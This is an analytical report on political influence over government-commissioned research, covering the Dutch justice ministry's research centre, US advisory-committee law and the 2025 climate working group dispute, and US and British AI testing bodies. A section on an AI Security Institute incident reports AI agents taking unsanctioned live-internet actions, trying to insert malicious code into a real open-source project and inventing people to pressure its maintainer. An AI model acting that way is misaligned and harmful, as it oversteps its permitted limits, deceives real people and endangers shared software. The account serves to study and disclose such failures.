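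The inquiry surveyed 673 people. Among the centre's own researchers, 29% had experienced unwanted influence in the previous two years, as had 23% of outside researchers. Only 51 of the centre's researchers answered, so the 29% represents 15 people. Only 3% of the centre's researchers admitted changing results for policy reasons, but 9% of outside researchers said they had seen the centre's staff do so. De Graaf and Hertogh, who both sat on the inquiry, see this as a sign that researchers judge their own conduct too favourably. The comparison is only suggestive, because several witnesses can report the same incident.

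Officials raised methodological objections, invited junior researchers to meet a senior director, or telephoned the head of the centre, but they almost never gave orders. The inquiry admitted that it often could not tell a political objection from a scientific one, since an official who dislikes a finding will naturally look for weak points in the method. Sometimes the pressure came through the centre's own management. In an evaluation of a law on storing telecommunications data, its director ordered more fieldwork, which changed nothing, and had the researchers rewrite a critical chapter that the steering committee had already accepted.

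Officials pressed hard for quick results from a study of entry bans for migrants because the study mattered to a bill making illegal residence a crime. They widened the study's scope after the plan was settled, and senior officials received provisional results before the steering committee did. The pressure stopped after the government withdrew the bill in a political deal in May 2014. This timing suggests that officials cared about more than the quality of the research.

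Officials could also control how a report reached the public without changing its text. The official release of the telecommunications study was held back for the ministry's formal response. Political sensitivity delayed that response, and the release came the day after parliament had debated the matter. The study became public early only because the publisher sent out copies by mistake. About 10% of the centre's researchers had seen a report delayed or withheld for policy reasons. In another case, the ministry announced that its approach to serious crimes had reduced reoffending, although the researchers had explicitly found no causal link.

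### What the Dutch rules changed

The centre already had a 2016 protocol that banned the ministry from ordering changes to methods or results. It had little effect because officials could press for changes without ordering them. Before the scandal, fewer than a quarter of the centre's researchers knew the protocol's contents well.

In January 2019, Grapperhaus announced stricter rules in *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid* (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, 2019). The centre would move to a separate building, and a ministerial regulation would protect its independence. Officials could comment on studies only through the steering committee. If they disagreed with the centre about the research plan or who should get a contract, the centre would decide. The minister also reported that the lead researchers of the four studies that the last inquiry examined stood by their reports.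 This is only mildly reassuring, because few researchers would disown their work to the ministry that had requested it.

Paul 't Hart, whom the ministry appointed to monitor the changes, had found no new cases of improper influence by September 2021. In his final report, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Terug Naar Gezond Verstand en het Goede Gesprek*, he writes that the centre's staff felt the rules gave them something to fall back on. Steering committees now generally had one policy official instead of several. But the rules did not cover the large share of the ministry's research that never passed through the centre, and the ministry had not kept up the sessions in which officials and researchers discussed their roles. Some officials had become nervous about what they put in an email, which may have reduced the pressure but may also have left less evidence of it.

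### From contract researchers to panels

The British survey found the strongest link between influence and favourable reports at the stage when research questions are set, which indicates that this stage is the most open to influence. The Dutch study of cannabis law shows why such influence is hard to police. Dutch research rules let a ministry help decide what to study but not how to study it. This division is sensible because a department that pays for research needs answers it can use, but it also lets the ministry influence the questions.

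This result probably applies to panels better than the others do, because panels also receive their questions from the commissioning body. The White House task force, for example, named the three areas that PCAST's report on AI risk should cover. A well-known panel member can object to narrow terms of reference more safely than a researcher who needs the next contract, but only if she notices early enough what they exclude.

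The results on drafts apply less well to panels. Most panel members have other jobs and a public reputation, which should help them resist pressure. But Page attributes the academics' resistance partly to research managers inside departments, who stood between them and the officials responsible for the policy. A panel whose secretariat comes from the policy department lacks this protection, and officials there may not need to ask for changes because they write the first draft.

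Panels also tend to handle more contentious subjects than the average contract study does. The Dutch inquiry found that pressure grew with political sensitivity. The LSE group could not compare topics without risking its respondents' anonymity. Pressure on a panel that judges a minister's flagship policy could therefore be greater than these surveys suggest.

The closest evidence about panels comes from the Dutch steering committees, groups of experts usually chaired by a professor. About 24% of their former members reported unwanted influence, about the same share as among outside researchers. Several described officials openly asking for changes at meetings and the committee refusing. One former member thought the weakness was instead the influence that officials exerted before the committee existed, when they and the centre were settling the research plan.

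## What United States law requires of advisory panels

American law regulates an advisory panel before its first meeting, when one former member of a Dutch steering committee thought officials had most influence. Congress passed the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) in 1972, after a House committee had studied complaints that advisory groups were multiplying and that agencies ran them inconsistently and out of sight. Stuessy and Marchsteiner quote a Senate report from that year, which warned that unscrutinised committees could exert "subjective influence not in the public interest" on federal decision-makers. Legislators therefore worried mainly that outsiders would sway officials, and only one clause of the Act addresses the risk of officials swaying outsiders.

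### What the Act requires

The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) generally applies when the president or an agency seeks advice from a group by setting up one that includes at least one outsider, or by controlling one that someone else set up. Before the committee may meet or take any action, the agency must file a charter stating the committee's mission and duties. Copies go to Congress and to the General Services Administration (GSA), which oversees advisory committees across the government.

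The agency must announce meetings in advance and hold them in public unless it has a legal ground for closing them, such as classified material. It must also let the public inspect the committee's papers, including those officials prepared for it. This access is the Act's main protection against selective disclosure, because outsiders who know the subject can point out what a briefing omits, but they can't do so if the briefing is secret.

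A federal official must call or approve each meeting and attend it, and may end it. These rules stop a committee from going beyond its task, but they also require the kind of official presence that caused a scandal at SAGE.

Two further duties directly concern independence. A law that creates a committee must require its membership to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and include provisions to ensure that the committee's advice will not be "inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or by any special interest". Both duties clearly apply to committees that Congress creates, but presidents and agency heads who create their own committees must follow them only "to the extent they are applicable", which leaves room to argue that the duties do not apply.

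The clause on influence has other weaknesses. The Act does not define "inappropriately", and it calls for provisions against influence instead of prohibiting it. An agency could arguably comply by adding a paragraph to the charter.

Courts disagree about whether they can enforce fair balance. Of the three appeals judges who considered a food safety committee with no consumer advocates in 1989, one thought it was balanced enough, one thought courts had no standard for judging balance, and one would have ruled the committee unlawful. Among other appeals courts, one held in 1999 that judges can review balance, and another held in 2008 that they could not do so for a trade committee. Challengers do best in extreme cases. In 2020 a judge ruled against a national commission on policing whose members all came from law enforcement, and the 2026 ruling that suspended most of the federal vaccine advisers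 relied partly on fair balance.

### Groups outside the Act

An official who wants advice from five outsiders without publicity has several lawful options. She can hire them as regular employees, because FACA does not cover groups made up entirely of federal staff. She can put them on a subcommittee that reports to a chartered committee rather than directly to the agency. Or she can consult each of them separately, since FACA covers only advice from groups.

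Using a contractor can also keep a panel outside FACA. The Act covers a group set up by someone other than the government only if the government actually manages or controls it. In 1990 an appeals court held that the Act did not apply to an expert panel that a contractor had assembled for the Food and Drug Administration. Intelligence agencies have their own exemption, which the director of national intelligence used for the 2013 surveillance review.

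These gaps have reasonable purposes, since an official could hardly work if every conversation with a professor needed a charter. But the gaps make the Act easiest to avoid for agencies that have good lawyers and strongly want privacy.

The National Academies, private bodies that carry out many studies for the government, follow separate rules. In 1997 an appeals court held that FACA covered one of their committees, and Congress amended the Act later that year. When an academy creates a committee under an agreement with an agency, the agency may now use the committee's advice only if no agency managed or controlled the committee. The academy chooses the members, publishes their names and short biographies, and invites comments on them. It must do its best to avoid conflicts of interest and must disclose any it considers unavoidable. Sessions for gathering evidence are generally open, but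 members can deliberate in private. The academy must also publish the names of the report's main outside reviewers.

These rules protect independence from the executive better than FACA's ordinary ones. The commissioning body still chooses the question and pays for the work, but it doesn't choose the members or sit in on their deliberations.

### Members whom nobody checked

GAO's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2004) examined how nine departments and agencies chose committee members and found a loophole in how they classified those members. A "special government employee" gives the government their own best judgment and must undergo a conflict-of-interest review. A "representative" speaks for a group, such as an industry or a trade union, and undergoes no such review because representatives are not expected to be neutral.

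The departments of agriculture, energy and the interior had appointed most or all of their members as representatives, even when they wanted impartial advice. Some members supposedly represented a field of expertise, so a department could appoint a toxicologist to represent toxicology without having to ask whether a chemical company was paying her.

Most of the nine bodies also did a poor job of checking that their committees were balanced. Only the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consistently collected information about the views of members appointed as special government employees and used it to balance its committees. GAO assessed how agencies checked for bias but did not judge whether any particular committee was biased. It recommended wider use of public nominations, structured interviews with candidates and, for controversial subjects, public comment on proposed members.

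A member of Congress then asked whether agencies could take candidates' politics into account. GAO's *Legal Principles Applicable to Selection of Federal Advisory Committee Members* (2004) concluded that they generally could, when choosing either representatives or special government employees. Congress has banned the practice for some committees, including many that advise the health department. For other committees, it may be unlawful if a candidate's politics have no bearing on the work, but a rejected candidate would have to prove that the decision depended on their politics. The fair balance rule can even give an agency a reason to ask about candidates' politics, since it may need to balance them. GAO's position helps explain how committees' politics could shift with the presidency, as Feinstein and Hemel found.

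Later changes only partly fixed these problems. The government's ethics office issued clearer guidance on representatives, though it had denied that its earlier guidance was at fault. In 2008 GAO told Congress that some agencies still appeared to misuse the category. GSA began requiring a "membership balance plan" from agencies that set up committees on their own authority. The Act does not mention such plans, so the requirement lasts only as long as GSA keeps it. In December 2025 GSA rewrote its regulation to remove parts that the statute did not require, and moved some of the deleted material into non-binding guidance.

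### The Climate Working Group

A 2025 dispute over climate science tested most of these rules. That spring Chris Wright, the energy secretary, invited five outsiders to write a report on the effects of greenhouse gases. Curry (2025), in *New Climate Assessment Report from US DOE*, names them as John Christy, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick, Roy Spencer and herself, and quotes Wright's description of them as "a diverse team of independent experts". The Energy Department did not file a charter or announce any meetings.

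The report mattered because EPA wanted to repeal its 2009 "endangerment finding", which states that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. That finding is the basis for federal climate rules. The group delivered a draft on 27 May, and the department published the report on 29 July as EPA proposed the repeal. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, one of EPA's alternative justifications relied heavily on the May draft.

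Climate scientists Andrew Dessler and Robert Kopp organised a reply. It had more than 80 contributors, ran to over 430 pages and alleged numerous errors and omissions, according to Axios' *Mockery of science* (2025). Dessler and Kopp's (2025) summary in *Climate Experts’ Review of the DOE Climate Working Group Report* argues that the evidence of danger had grown stronger since 2009 and that the five authors had failed to represent this. Curry welcomed the reply as exactly the kind of response the group had hoped to stimulate, according to MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. Open debate after publication has value, but EPA had already used the draft in its proposal.

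The National Academies also reviewed the evidence and concluded that the science linking emissions to public harm had strengthened, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*. This comes close to giving the same question to two panels with different members, and they reached opposite conclusions. The difference in membership is the most likely explanation, though the panels also differed in their working methods and in what their sponsors hoped to hear.

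### The lawsuit

The campaign group Environmental Defense Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued on 12 August 2025. Their complaint, Environmental Defense Fund (2025), alleges that the advisory panel had no member who agreed with the scientific consensus on the effects of climate change.

NPR (2025) reports that Wright disbanded the group in a letter dated 3 September. In its response to the lawsuit, due the next day, the government argued that there was no longer anything to decide. Its only other defence of the group was that the regulations make an exception for groups "assembled to exchange facts or information" with officials.

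On 17 September the federal judge, William Young (2025), rejected that defence. He thought the exception suited looser gatherings, such as a 1970s White House programme that brought in new people every two weeks to exchange views with officials, whereas the climate group had fixed members and a report to write. In his view, officials' comments on one draft did not turn the work into an exchange of information. The report's conclusion also urged policymakers to weigh the benefits of carbon dioxide and the costs of climate action, and Young wrote that calling this a mere literature review "borders on sophistry".

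Young nevertheless refused to issue an emergency order. The plaintiffs wanted the group's records before EPA's comment period closed on 22 September. He agreed that lacking the records injured them, but found the injury was not irreparable because they could later challenge any final rule that relied on the report.

In December the government stopped contesting the claim, though its lawyer insisted there were "really no concessions", according to Clark (2025) in *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. Young gave the department two weeks to hand over the records. In January he also ordered it to name the government employees who had reviewed the draft. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he reasoned that the public had a compelling interest in how the group had produced its report because the public had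 been unable to take part in the group's work.

### What the records show about officials

The government released more than 68,000 pages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Newly Disclosed Records Show Trump Administration’s Unlawful Actions* (2026) quotes the most damaging passages, as a litigant would, but gives page references so that others can check them.

Officials set the question that the climate report was to answer. In April, one told the authors that their "exact charge" was to update the science relevant to EPA's endangerment finding, and that EPA wanted the document to carry the Energy Department's brand. *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss* (Waldman, 2026) reports that Travis Fisher, the adviser who organised the project, sent the authors the relevant passages of the Clean Air Act to help with "targeting your work".

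They also controlled the timing. The group apparently had an initial deadline of 30 April, only weeks after it started, and Fisher later promised to pass on a new "interim/rushed" deadline from EPA. The Union counted at least 18 private meetings of the group. One official stressed "the importance of our silence and restraint" until the work was finished. Waldman (2026), in *DOE sees bigger role for climate contrarians, records show*, found that two officials had used private email accounts.

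The authors, however, controlled the text. They had accepted the job on condition that nobody in government would edit their work, and they wrote in the report that officials had met this condition. Released emails, the first from Christy (2025), support that claim. In July, Fisher reminded the authors that they had "the ultimate pen on the report".

The same message shows that the department's internal review could have changed little. On a Saturday, ten days before publication, Fisher told the authors that he had sent the report to eight reviewers, five from national laboratories and three from the department's Office of Science. He wanted their comments by Monday evening. After reading the first set, he guessed that the authors would reject most of the comments. One reviewer wrote that the many topics needed more time, according to Waldman, and others called passages misleading or unjustified.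 McKitrick told Waldman that the authors had enough time to go through all the comments carefully and revise the draft, and that they had done so. But the Union reports that EPA had asked officials to avoid major edits that would change the page numbers.

Spencer says that nobody pressured the authors over their conclusions and that officials told them to address science, not policy. This is believable, because officials had little need to pressure them after choosing these five people and this question. He also says that officials did not tell the authors how they would use the report. This is harder to accept, because he had written to the group in April that he hoped their work would raise enough "reasonable scientific doubt" to call EPA's original reasoning into question.

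Emails about a second assignment, a critique of the government's National Climate Assessment, show that formal terms of reference can mislead. In June McKitrick circulated his own revision of the letter meant to give the group its instructions, and the same day he suggested that Fisher tell them "what the higher-ups are really looking for". A reader of the finished letter would have assumed that officials wrote it and the group simply followed it.

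EPA's role is less clear. The agency told Inside Climate News that it "did not engage at all" with the group (*Trump Administration Dropped Controversial Climate Report From Its Decision*). But Energy Department officials passed on EPA's wishes and offered to put authors in touch with EPA's lawyers, so the statement could be literally true but misleading.

### The remedy and what it deters

The plaintiffs wanted more than documents. Environmental Defense Fund's *Plaintiffs’ Brief on Remedies with Respect to the Department of Energy* (2026) asked Young to cancel the group's creation, remove the report from the department's website and bar the department from giving the group more work. It also asked him to declare the group unbalanced and inappropriately influenced by the appointing authority or a special interest. If he refused to order the report's removal or to bar further work, the plaintiffs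 wanted him to bar the department from using the report. Courts had imposed such bans before. In 1994, for example, an appeals court upheld an order that kept the Interior Department from using an unlawful panel's work.

The judgment of 30 January 2026 was much narrower. According to Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, Young declared that FACA had applied to the group and that the government had remedied the plaintiffs' lack of information by disclosing the records. He dismissed EPA from the case because he saw no persuasive evidence that anyone outside the Energy Department had broken the Act. Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes his statement that the violations were "now established as a matter of law" and adds that the report was still on government websites.

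Young had also acknowledged in December that he had never considered the group's composition, but this no longer seemed to matter once the government stopped contesting the case. The lawsuit over an apparently one-sided panel therefore ended without a reasoned ruling on fair balance or on the appointing authority's influence.

By itself, this remedy gives an agency little reason to obey the law. To comply, the department would have needed a charter, public meetings and probably some members who disagreed with the rest, which would have been hard to fit into seven weeks. Since it didn't comply, it had to hand over, months later, records that it should have published anyway. The first release was due on 22 December, three months after EPA's comment period closed. The plaintiffs argued similarly in their brief that agencies would rarely comply if a committee only had to finish its work before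 anyone caught it.

But the secrecy may also have led EPA to drop the report. When EPA completed the repeal in February 2026, it said in a footnote that, because of concerns some commenters had raised, it was not relying on the report for any part of its decision. EPA instead used a legal argument about its powers, and the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program notes that the final repeal does not rest on the science at all. Young had pointed out in September that the plaintiffs could challenge a final rule based on the report, and EPA's lawyers presumably did not want to defend one. But commenters had attacked the report's science as well as its origins, so it is impossible to say how much FACA contributed to EPA's decision not to rely on it.

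FACA therefore probably deters an agency most when it needs a panel's report to defend a regulation in court. It deters much less when officials want a report to persuade the public, because there may be no regulation for a court to strike down. The publication of embarrassing emails hurts an agency either way, but officials could respond by writing fewer of them. A department that studied this case might also consult its chosen experts one at a time, or hire them.

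### The British code

FACA lets the public see the material officials gave a panel, but it gives the panel no general right to information that officials withheld. Britain's code of practice for scientific advisory committees, which is government guidance rather than a statute, does cover a department's refusals to share information.

The code is weaker on enforcement. A breach does not by itself give outsiders a claim in court. A minister who privately assembled five sympathetic scientists might also never call them a committee covered by the code. Campaigners could file freedom of information requests, but they could not use the code to get a court order releasing the group's emails.

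## Government AI testing bodies in the United States and Britain

CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), are parts of government, not outside panels. Both produce their own findings, and a panel that has to judge the risks of AI, such as PCAST, will probably get much of its technical evidence from bodies like these. Both have tested frontier models, the most capable of their time, with some of the developers' safeguards switched off, which few outside researchers can do.

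### What CAISSI does

Under President Biden, leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with a new AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. In late 2024 the institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. AISI's *Blog* lists both tests among its publications. Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the American institute in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the department's complaint that earlier officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. By October 2026 the centre had its present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super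 Intelligence, which uses the president's preferred term for AI.

NIST's official description, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, gives CAISSI several jobs. It makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests of their models, concentrating on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It examines foreign models for hidden malicious behaviour. It is also industry's main point of contact in the government and is supposed to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". These duties can conflict, because a published finding that an American model is dangerous could give a foreign regulator a reason to restrict it.

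CAISSI depends on AI developers as well as on the executive. A developer that dislikes one assessment can decline to hand over its next model. CAISSI's budget is only $10 million a year, which AP puts at about one-eighth of the British institute's.

### How much judgment goes into a test report

Test scores are in some ways harder to slant than a panel's opinion. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model (one that anybody can download) from the Chinese company Z.ai. CAISI's staff followed fair testing practices. They ran the model on their own cloud servers and first reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to make sure that they had set it up correctly. They also used a prompt from Z.ai without which the model's mathematics scores would have been 5–10% lower.

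The staff then measured the model's general abilities, its skill at cyberattacks, its resistance to hijacking and how readily it helped with dangerous requests. One test scored how far a model got in turning a known software flaw into a working attack. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 38% for Opus 4.8 and 57% for Mythos Preview, both made by Anthropic.

Someone still had to choose which results to emphasise. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build an attack without stating a malicious purpose. The section on safeguards reports both results, while the summary at the front mentions only the second. The choice is easy to defend because real attackers can disguise their purpose. But an official could also make a report kinder or harsher by changing which results it emphasises, without altering the results themselves.

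### The events of 2026

In April the White House forced out the centre's new director, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. Burns had been in the job for four days, according to Khanna (2026), a letter to Lutnick from a Democratic congressman. Some officials thought his removal stemmed from the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, the Hindustan Times' reprint of a June Wall Street Journal report. Chris Fall replaced him.

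On 2 June Trump signed an order on the security of advanced AI, directing agencies to draw up a framework under which developers could give the government access to their most powerful models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order expressly rules out using the framework for compulsory licensing.

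The following week, people familiar with the matter told the Journal that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The centre could continue testing models internally. White House officials had also made it take down an announcement of agreements with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's AI company. Microsoft described its own agreement publicly in *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*. When asked, a White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the request to stop publishing, and said the entire administration was working closely together.

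Fall resigned in July, after about three months. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director while keeping his other job.

The White House finished the testing framework by its deadline of 1 August. Semafor reported on 4 August that officials would brief companies that day but had declined to say whether they planned to publish it, and CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that they still had not published it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell which tests the government has promised to run or what should happen after a bad result. They will also find it harder to notice if officials drop a test because they dislike its results.

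Khanna wrote his letter on 13 August as the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. He asked Lutnick to justify, by 1 September, the departures of both directors, the removal of the documents about company agreements and the block on assessments. Because he belonged to the minority party, he could not compel a reply.

On 12 October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, according to CNA. The officials would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office. A senior Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage the centre. If so, the White House became involved at about the time Burns lost his job, well before the new testing order.

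On 8 November, AP reported that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, citing two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The centre still had no permanent head. An informal arrangement is harder to scrutinise than a formal transfer because it may leave no written record of who can instruct whom.

### What the centre went on publishing

AP's claim that the centre had stopped publishing its research is too sweeping. The centre released its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July (CAISI, 2026), more than a month after officials had reportedly told it to stop. Six days later it published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with its British counterpart. It has also continued to issue guidance. In early December, NIST's news page listed a CAISI draft on measuring how much AI helps people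 carry out tasks, with comments due by February 2027. The page showed no model assessment later than July, but it is an imperfect guide because it also omits the GLM-5.2 report.

Both July assessments were of Chinese models, and CAISI's published assessments had already leaned towards Chinese models before the June request. Those NIST lists between the centre's 2025 re-founding and that request include two on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Kimi K3's Chinese developer. American models appeared in these reports mostly for comparison. The July assessments may reflect this existing focus, though officials may also have held back reports on American models.

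CAISI's published reports describe the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail but contain far less about those of American models. An innocent reason for this imbalance is that CAISI can download a Chinese open-weight model without permission, but needs a company's cooperation to test an unreleased American one and may have to keep the results confidential. Even so, a panel that relied on the published reports would have a lopsided picture.

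Khanna complained mainly about another omission, the lack of a section on censorship in the GLM-5.2 report. CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek's models had covered censorship, and the administration had instructed the centre in its own AI plan to publish such findings "as appropriate". Evidence of Chinese censorship would help American industry rather than embarrass it, so the omission fits badly with the idea that officials suppress only results that would embarrass it. The centre was small and kept losing its directors, and it may simply have dropped the work.

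### Control or prominence

Critics told AP they feared that the White House was politicising the centre's work, and that its findings could be altered or toned down in deference to the tech industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, argued that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, which calls for discretion and secrecy, and neglecting risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

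Others expect the centre to gain from being closer to the president, because it would become more prominent and might get more money. This is a serious argument for a body with so little money, since a larger budget would let it test more models more thoroughly. Prominence also matters because an accurate assessment is of little use if nobody with power reads it. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

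Both sides may be right, because moving closer to the White House could give the centre's findings more influence inside government but make them less likely to reach the public or an outside panel.

National security is a good reason to withhold some details, since a thorough account of how a model breaks into software could help attackers. It is a weaker reason to withhold whole assessments. AISI published evaluations of the hacking abilities of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same year, and CAISSI's own July report included scores for both.

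No altered finding has come to light. Neither AP, the Journal nor Khanna identifies a test result that officials changed, and the critics AP cited were describing what could happen. There is stronger evidence that officials silenced the centre, though it rests largely on anonymous sources, and the July reports show that the halt was incomplete. The lack of a documented alteration is only mildly reassuring, because readers can't check an unpublished assessment for changes. The Dutch inquiry into the WODC needed thousands of emails to establish what officials had done there, and nobody has published a comparable record for CAISI.

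Officials in the executive also want different things from model testing. According to the Journal, Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted testing to give more weight to security, while the White House adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow innovation. OpenAI lobbied to protect the centre. Companies may well prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials, who might delay a release.

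A slanted finding could also hurt the company, since officials feuding with a developer might welcome a harsh assessment of its models as much as other officials would welcome a gentle one. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, in June and had lifted them by the end of the month. It is unclear whether CAISSI's tests played any part.

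Congress may soon be able to find out more, because Democrats won both chambers in the November elections and will run the committees from January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming chairs have promised to investigate AI companies and the White House's ties to industry. A committee with subpoena power could ask for drafts of CAISSI's assessments and officials' comments on them, which would be far better evidence than the reporting lines.

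A bill introduced on 10 November by Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would require reviews of powerful models before their release. The government would then no longer depend on the companies' goodwill. But the bill gives the National Security Agency access to the models, and analysts told the Journal that public reporting would probably end if security agencies took more control.

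### The British institute

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). Like CAISI, it gets access to models through voluntary agreements. AISI's end-of-year review describes closer work with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and says that the government's memoranda with several developers include commitments to work with the institute. AP's comparison implies a budget of roughly $80 million a year.

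The two bodies differ most in what they publish about American companies. Besides its evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. (A supply-chain attack hides malicious code in software that other people rely on.) AISI published this unfavourable finding even though it needs OpenAI's cooperation.

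Outsiders still can't tell what Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) withholds. It began testing models in November 2023 but didn't publish its first analysis of overall trends, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, until December 2025. Its long list of publications is a good sign, but it doesn't show what share of its tests the institute publishes.

### An incident in AISI's own tests

A better test of a state body's candour is whether it publishes its own mistakes. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by asking AI agents to break into them. To see the most the models could do, it had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving the system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from.

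AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published about a week later, describes 19 unsanctioned actions that agents took on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project, then invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

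The institute admitted several faults. It had misconfigured some tasks, which made them seem impossible to complete within the intended limits when they were not. It had not told the agents to leave real people alone. It had no system for watching the tests as they ran, and it had been too slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still safe with more capable models. Staff shut everything down within about an hour of noticing the problem, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier, on 25 July.

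AISI followed up on the incident on 23 October with a study of why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. Its researchers gave the model a summary of its actions so far and let it continue. They repeatedly edited the summary to say that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When asked separately, the model often agreed that attacking would be harmful.

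Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models, so AISI's mistakes can't be the whole explanation. But the replays started from a chosen point in the original run, so they don't show how often the model would get that far by itself.

The October study dealt mainly with the model's failings, which are more comfortable for AISI to discuss than its own. But AISI had already described its own failings in August, when it also said it intended to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. Such a review could check whether AISI's list of its errors was complete. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes that included the work still to be done.

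How much credit AISI deserves depends on whether it could have kept quiet. The malicious code was on a public website, and the maintainer had seen and rejected it. AISI also had to warn GitHub, the company that hosts the project, and other people affected. With so many outsiders aware of parts of the incident, even an agency that cared only about its reputation might have disclosed it first. Still, nobody forced AISI to publish a 35-page technical report within days or to list its own errors in detail.

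The incident also helped the institute in one respect, because a body that tests for dangerous behaviour looks more necessary when it finds some. AISI wrote that this was "precisely the kind of behaviour AISI exists to uncover", although a general security alarm had caught it and the test was designed to find something else. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected a stunt to show off how powerful the developers' models were. That is hard to believe, because the report spends so much space on the tester's own errors.

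The episode is good evidence that a government testing body will sometimes publish against its own interests and those of companies it depends on. It is weaker evidence of what would happen if a finding threatened ministers, because they had little at stake in a badly designed cyber test. It would be a harder test of independence if AISI found that a model was unsafe just after the government had bought it for public services. The American centre also published assessments regularly until the White House reportedly told it to stop, so AISI's record may show only that no minister has yet asked it to stop.

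## Expert panels on AI appointed by governments

Many of the people who know most about AI work for the companies that sell it, so a government appointing an expert panel on AI has to decide how many of them to include. President Trump appointed many of them to PCAST, the science council that the White House task force asked in October 2026 for a report on AI risk.

### The request to PCAST

The task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, consists mainly of senior officials, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It has 120 days to write its own report on AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *US AI task force, led by Jay Clayton, to report*. Gold reported that it adopted its charter on 15 October, so the deadline is 12 February 2027. It can have more time if needed, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI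 czar*. PCAST's report will presumably feed into the task force's report, but press accounts of the first meeting mention no deadline for the council.

The council's three areas are loosely defined. "Model control and accountability" could mean keeping an AI system from escaping its developer's control, or deciding who pays when a system does damage. NDTV, which carried Bloomberg's report of the meeting, writes that the council will evaluate "those and other concerns", so its work may extend beyond the three areas. Job losses are not among the three, although NDTV describes alarm about job losses as one of the main public worries.

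The executive has made its preferences clear. Trump had called fears about AI a "hoax", according to WSVN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), and he has rejected calls for more regulation. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that the task force would leave the management of AI's risks mainly to industry. The task force's report must cover the possible consequences of excessive regulation, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The same article reports that the charter proposes examining whether to require AI companies by law to report security breaches, so the executive has not ruled out every new duty for them.

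The task force has also begun settling some of these matters without waiting for the council. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that in October its leaders warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Four weeks later, officials at a task force meeting urged agencies to limit legal liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, so that companies would be more willing to report them. The Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News attributes this account to an anonymous official quoted by Bloomberg.

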